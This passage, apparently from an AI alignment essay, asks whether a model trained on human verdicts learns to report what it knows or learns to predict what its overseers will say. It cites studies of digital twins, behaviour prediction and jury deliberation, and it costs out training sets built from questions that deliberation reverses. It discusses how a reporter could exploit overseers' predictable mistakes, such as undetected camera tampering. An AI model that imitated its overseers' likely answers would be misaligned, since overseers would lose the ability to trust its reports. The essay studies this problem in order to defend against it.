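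People were harder to predict in five economic games played for real money. Simulations of them based on interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated people played more rationally than the real ones.

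Studies of *digital twins*, language models given one person's data so that they answer as that person would, have had less success. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built a dataset from about 2,000 people who answered over 500 questions, and repeated some experiments to measure how consistently people answered. Its twins predicted answers to held-out questions with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the consistency people showed when retested.

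Peng, Gui and colleagues then ran 19 new studies with people from the same group (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question averaged only 0.20.

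That low correlation measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another. An overseer is one person or team answering many questions, so developers who want to protect it need to know how well a reporter can predict the way its verdicts vary from question to question. Peng and colleagues note that the interview study computed correlations across questions for each person and found much higher values. Their own result shows that knowing 500 of a person's answers adds little to a model's general knowledge of people. It does not show how well the same model could predict one overseer after training on thousands of that overseer's verdicts.

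Training models on human answers helps them predict what people will say. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on over a million recorded decisions. It predicted individuals' answers with an average accuracy of 50.4% across 29 areas of behavior, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. Chiron's prediction training did not include some of those areas.

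If the overseer is a large panel, a reporter can ignore individual quirks. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model that can run on a laptop estimated how groups of Europeans had answered opinion surveys. On average, about 6% of the responses would have had to change for its estimate to be exact, which matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On new questions its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the two larger models. As with Oh and Gobet's models, extra computation improved accuracy mainly on unfamiliar questions.

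### Choosing questions that reverse first impressions

This suggests that human verdicts on ordinary questions are fairly easy to guess. Defenders of the approach can reply that developers could instead train on questions where careful thought overturns the first impression, so that a reporter that guesses from a quick look would fail.

Such questions are a minority. In the jury studies, the final verdict reversed the first ballot in about one case in ten. Evans and colleagues give no comparable figure, but they complain that fast and slow judgments were too similar, which suggests that reversals were uncommon in their data too. Finding this minority takes a lot of work, because developers have to run the full deliberation on every question to learn which verdicts change.

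Collecting only reversals would also backfire. If the training set consists of yes-or-no questions on which every first impression is wrong, a reporter can always be right by giving the opposite of the first impression. The set is hardest for a reporter that relies on first impressions when half of them hold up after deliberation. If deliberation reverses one first impression in ten, building a balanced set of 100,000 questions requires about 500,000 deliberations to find 50,000 reversals. If each deliberation takes an hour, that is 250 working years, compared with 50 for 100,000 ordinary labels.

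The developers could save time by concentrating on questions where people are unsure at first, or where a jury's first vote is close. If this only finds questions that could go either way, the verdicts remain hard to predict. But a rule that could identify reversals without any deliberation would be equally useful to a reporter.

Whether a model can learn the pattern of reversals is therefore crucial. Some reversals clearly follow a pattern. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but a little algebra shows that it costs 5. A network trained on a few such puzzles will recognize the next one, though the algebra is also easy to do.

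Jury research offers weaker clues. Devine and colleagues report that the first juror to switch sides predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did, but an outside predictor wouldn't see the switch. Jurors' personal characteristics improved predictions of their individual preferences by only 5 to 15%. In mock juries, a minority arguing for acquittal wins more often than one arguing for conviction. A predictor could easily learn this pattern, but Waters and Hans didn't find it in real trials.

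Adding more reversals to the training set is meant to defeat quick guesses, but it would also teach a reporter to guess quickly which questions are reversals. Suppose a quick test flags 80% of the questions on which deliberation will reverse the first impression, and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If one in ten ordinary questions is a reversal, a reporter that switched its answer whenever the test flagged a question would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 10% if it ignored the test. On a training set where half the questions are reversals, it would still be wrong 20% of the time using the test, but 50% of the time ignoring it.

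Even so, the selection could help the translator considerably. In the SmartVault example, the translator beat the cheap simulator as long as λ stayed below about 9 × 10^-9. Suppose the cheap simulator now disagrees with 20% of the labels, and everything else stays the same. The limit becomes

(0.2 − 0.001) / (1,000,000 − 10,000) ≈ 2 × 10^-7,

which is about 22 times higher. These questions also have an advantage over encrypted messages and time-lock puzzles. They look like any other question, so a reporter can't easily learn to translate on them and imitate people everywhere else.

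The calculation assumes that careful thought reaches the truth. In the 2018 study, slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had expected. In the review by Devine and colleagues, juries were fairly good at catching factual errors during deliberation, but jurors often misunderstood the judge's instructions and rarely corrected each other's mistakes about the law. Pretrial publicity and evidence the judge had told them to disregard also swayed their verdicts. Systematic mistakes like these, which survive deliberation, give a simulator an advantage over a translator.

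The selection also leaves out the cases that worry developers most, such as camera tampering that no person understands. People would not reverse their first impression of these cases after an hour's thought, so no question of this kind enters the training set with the right label.

### Assistants and months of research

People would probably change their minds more often if they deliberated for longer and with better tools. AI assistants could point out flaws that people miss on a first look. If this raised the share of reversals from 10% to 30%, finding 50,000 reversals would take about 167,000 deliberations instead of 500,000. The assistants might also make the final verdicts more accurate, which would help the translator. But much of the deliberation would then happen inside a model, and a second model can sometimes reach the same kind of verdict without the written reasoning, as the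 distilled judges showed.

If each label took three months of research, 100,000 labels would take 25,000 working years. Evans and colleagues proposed reducing this time by collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones. When they hid the slow judgment for 97% of the person-question pairs in training, the lowest error rose only from 0.098 to 0.112 on Fermi questions and from 0.123 to 0.127 on Politifact. But this method would undermine the defense, because most of the training labels would be first impressions, and a reporter that learned to predict first impressions would fit them very well.

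Research can also gather new observations, which thinking alone cannot do. An investigator might interview a witness, run an experiment or walk into the vault and touch the diamond. Computation on the original question cannot reveal what the investigator will find, so a simulator given only what people knew at the start can at best assign probabilities to the findings. If the predictor has already inferred the fact, the translator can report it, but so can a simulator that reads the predictor's state, as with the encrypted messages.

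This is the most favorable case for long deliberation, and it does not depend on human thought being hard to predict. It works only where an investigation can uncover the truth, and developers have the resources to use it for only a small number of questions. We also don't know how often it would overturn a first impression. The slow judgments in the 2018 study took eight minutes at most, and the jury studies compare votes cast after everyone had heard the evidence.
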